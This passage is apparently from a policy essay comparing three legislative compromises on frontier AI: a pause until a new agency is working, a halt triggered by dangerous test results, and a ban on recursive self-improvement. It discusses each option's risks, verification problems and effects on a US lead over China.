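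Alarm about AI can also lead governments to tighten their own control over the technology instead of banning it or creating an independent regulator. Leicht's August essay *Locked Down* describes American officials considering limits on open models, restricting frontier systems to trusted partners and giving intelligence agencies more control over AI policy. Meanwhile, the administration declined to publish its long-awaited framework for frontier AI. Leicht expects governments increasingly to treat AI as a weapon they must control. A government that controlled frontier AI for its military value might keep it from the public while developing it as fast as possible, which would satisfy neither supporters of a pause nor supporters of regulation.

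### A pause until an agency is working

Three compromises would combine parts of a ban with parts of a regulator. The Sanders-Casar bill contains one of them, a pause that lasts until a new department is working. It resembles what the blogger Scott Alexander called a "regulatory pause" in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of the Effective Altruism Forum debate. Under most regulatory bills, companies can continue development while officials write rules, so they benefit from slow rulemaking. The main advantage of this pause is that companies would have to wait for the department, so they would want it to have its staff, budget and rules as soon as possible.

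They would also want the easiest possible rules. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping all further progress, from "green-lighting", which means deciding when developers can safely take another step. Red-lighting is simpler, and an agency might have offices and a published rule book long before it could green-light. A statute would therefore have to define a "working" agency by what it can do, such as testing a frontier model without the developer's help.

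Nobody could predict how long the pause would last. Suppose the United States had a seven-month lead over a Chinese rival working at full speed. If the agency were ready in three months, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was, the United States would still be ahead. If it took three and a half years, as the consumer bureau's mortgage rules did, the United States would be almost three years behind. A deadline in the statute would limit the loss, but companies could then obstruct the agency and wait for the date. This compromise would also be nearly as hard to pass as a ban, because the whole industry would have to stop on the first day.

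### A halt triggered by test results

A law that stopped a company only when tests showed danger would be much easier to pass than a pause, because no company would have to stop as soon as it was signed. Amodei's proposed power to hold back models until safeguards catch up works this way, as does the FRONTIER Act's halt order in an emergency.

Westover and Sheffield object that blocking dangerous models would be a poor way to control the pace of AI development, even with a perfect test. Spies or criminals could steal the method for building a model that its developer had agreed not to release. Companies would have a reason to avoid tests in which agents might misbehave. A halt could also come at short notice, when governments had little time left to negotiate. Finally, other countries would find a promise to stop later less credible than an actual stop now.

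Real tests are far from perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches nine in ten dangerous models, and that companies build ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If a test caught 90 in 100 of the models it should stop, and ten such models were tested, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one got through. If the test caught 99 in 100, the chance would be about 10 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint specified its preemption of state laws far more fully than its measurement methods or thresholds, and that most of what the system needed did not exist.

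If the government bore the burden of proof, as in the FRONTIER Act, weak tests would rarely stop anyone. If companies instead had to show that their models were safe, the same tests would stop every sufficiently capable model, assuming Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody knows how to show this. A few words in the statute could therefore turn this compromise into something close to a pause, so companies would fight over them more than over anything else in the bill.

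Legislators also need to decide who determines that a law's triggering condition has been met. LawAI has proposed laws that take effect only once AI can cheaply automate compliance with them, so that people who want rules now and people who want them later can agree on a condition in advance. In its example, the Secretary of Commerce would decide when the condition was met, and LawAI concedes that an administration hostile to regulation could put off the decision. A halt triggered by test results would need a deadline for publishing them and a right for someone else, perhaps a state attorney general, to sue if the government withheld them.

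### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

Khanna's bill would ban only AI that improves itself. It might attract the widest support of the three, since it leaves current products alone and Amodei also opposes full recursive self-improvement. It targets the development most likely to move too fast for regulators, evaluators and treaty inspectors. If Congress can pass only one prohibition in the next few years, this is probably the best candidate.

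The difficulty is still where to draw the line, since AI already does much of the research. Westover and Sheffield suggest rules that avoid the question by using dates and quantities:

- Companies could not use a model for AI research until six months after they made it.
- They could not use any model made after January 2026 for AI research at all.
- They could spend only a fixed amount of computing power on AI research, such as nothing, or 10 percent of the level at the end of 2026.

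An inspector can check a date or a quantity without judging how dangerous a model is, but the length of a delay matters a great deal. Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, reaching the capability he fears would take six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait per generation would total 12 weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months, and a six-month wait would total three years.

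Countries would have difficulty verifying each other's compliance with these rules. A company does its research on internal computers, and only the most intrusive inspections would reveal which model had suggested an experiment. A cap on research computing would be somewhat easier to check than the other two, as long as inspectors could tell research from ordinary use.

If China did not join, the ban would also fail in the circumstances it is meant for. Suppose American companies have a seven-month lead and keep improving at today's speed, while Chinese companies let AI take over their research. If that makes Chinese progress only a tenth faster than American progress, the Chinese companies need almost six years to catch up, and the ban does the United States little harm. But they catch up in ten weeks if it makes them four times as fast as the Americans.
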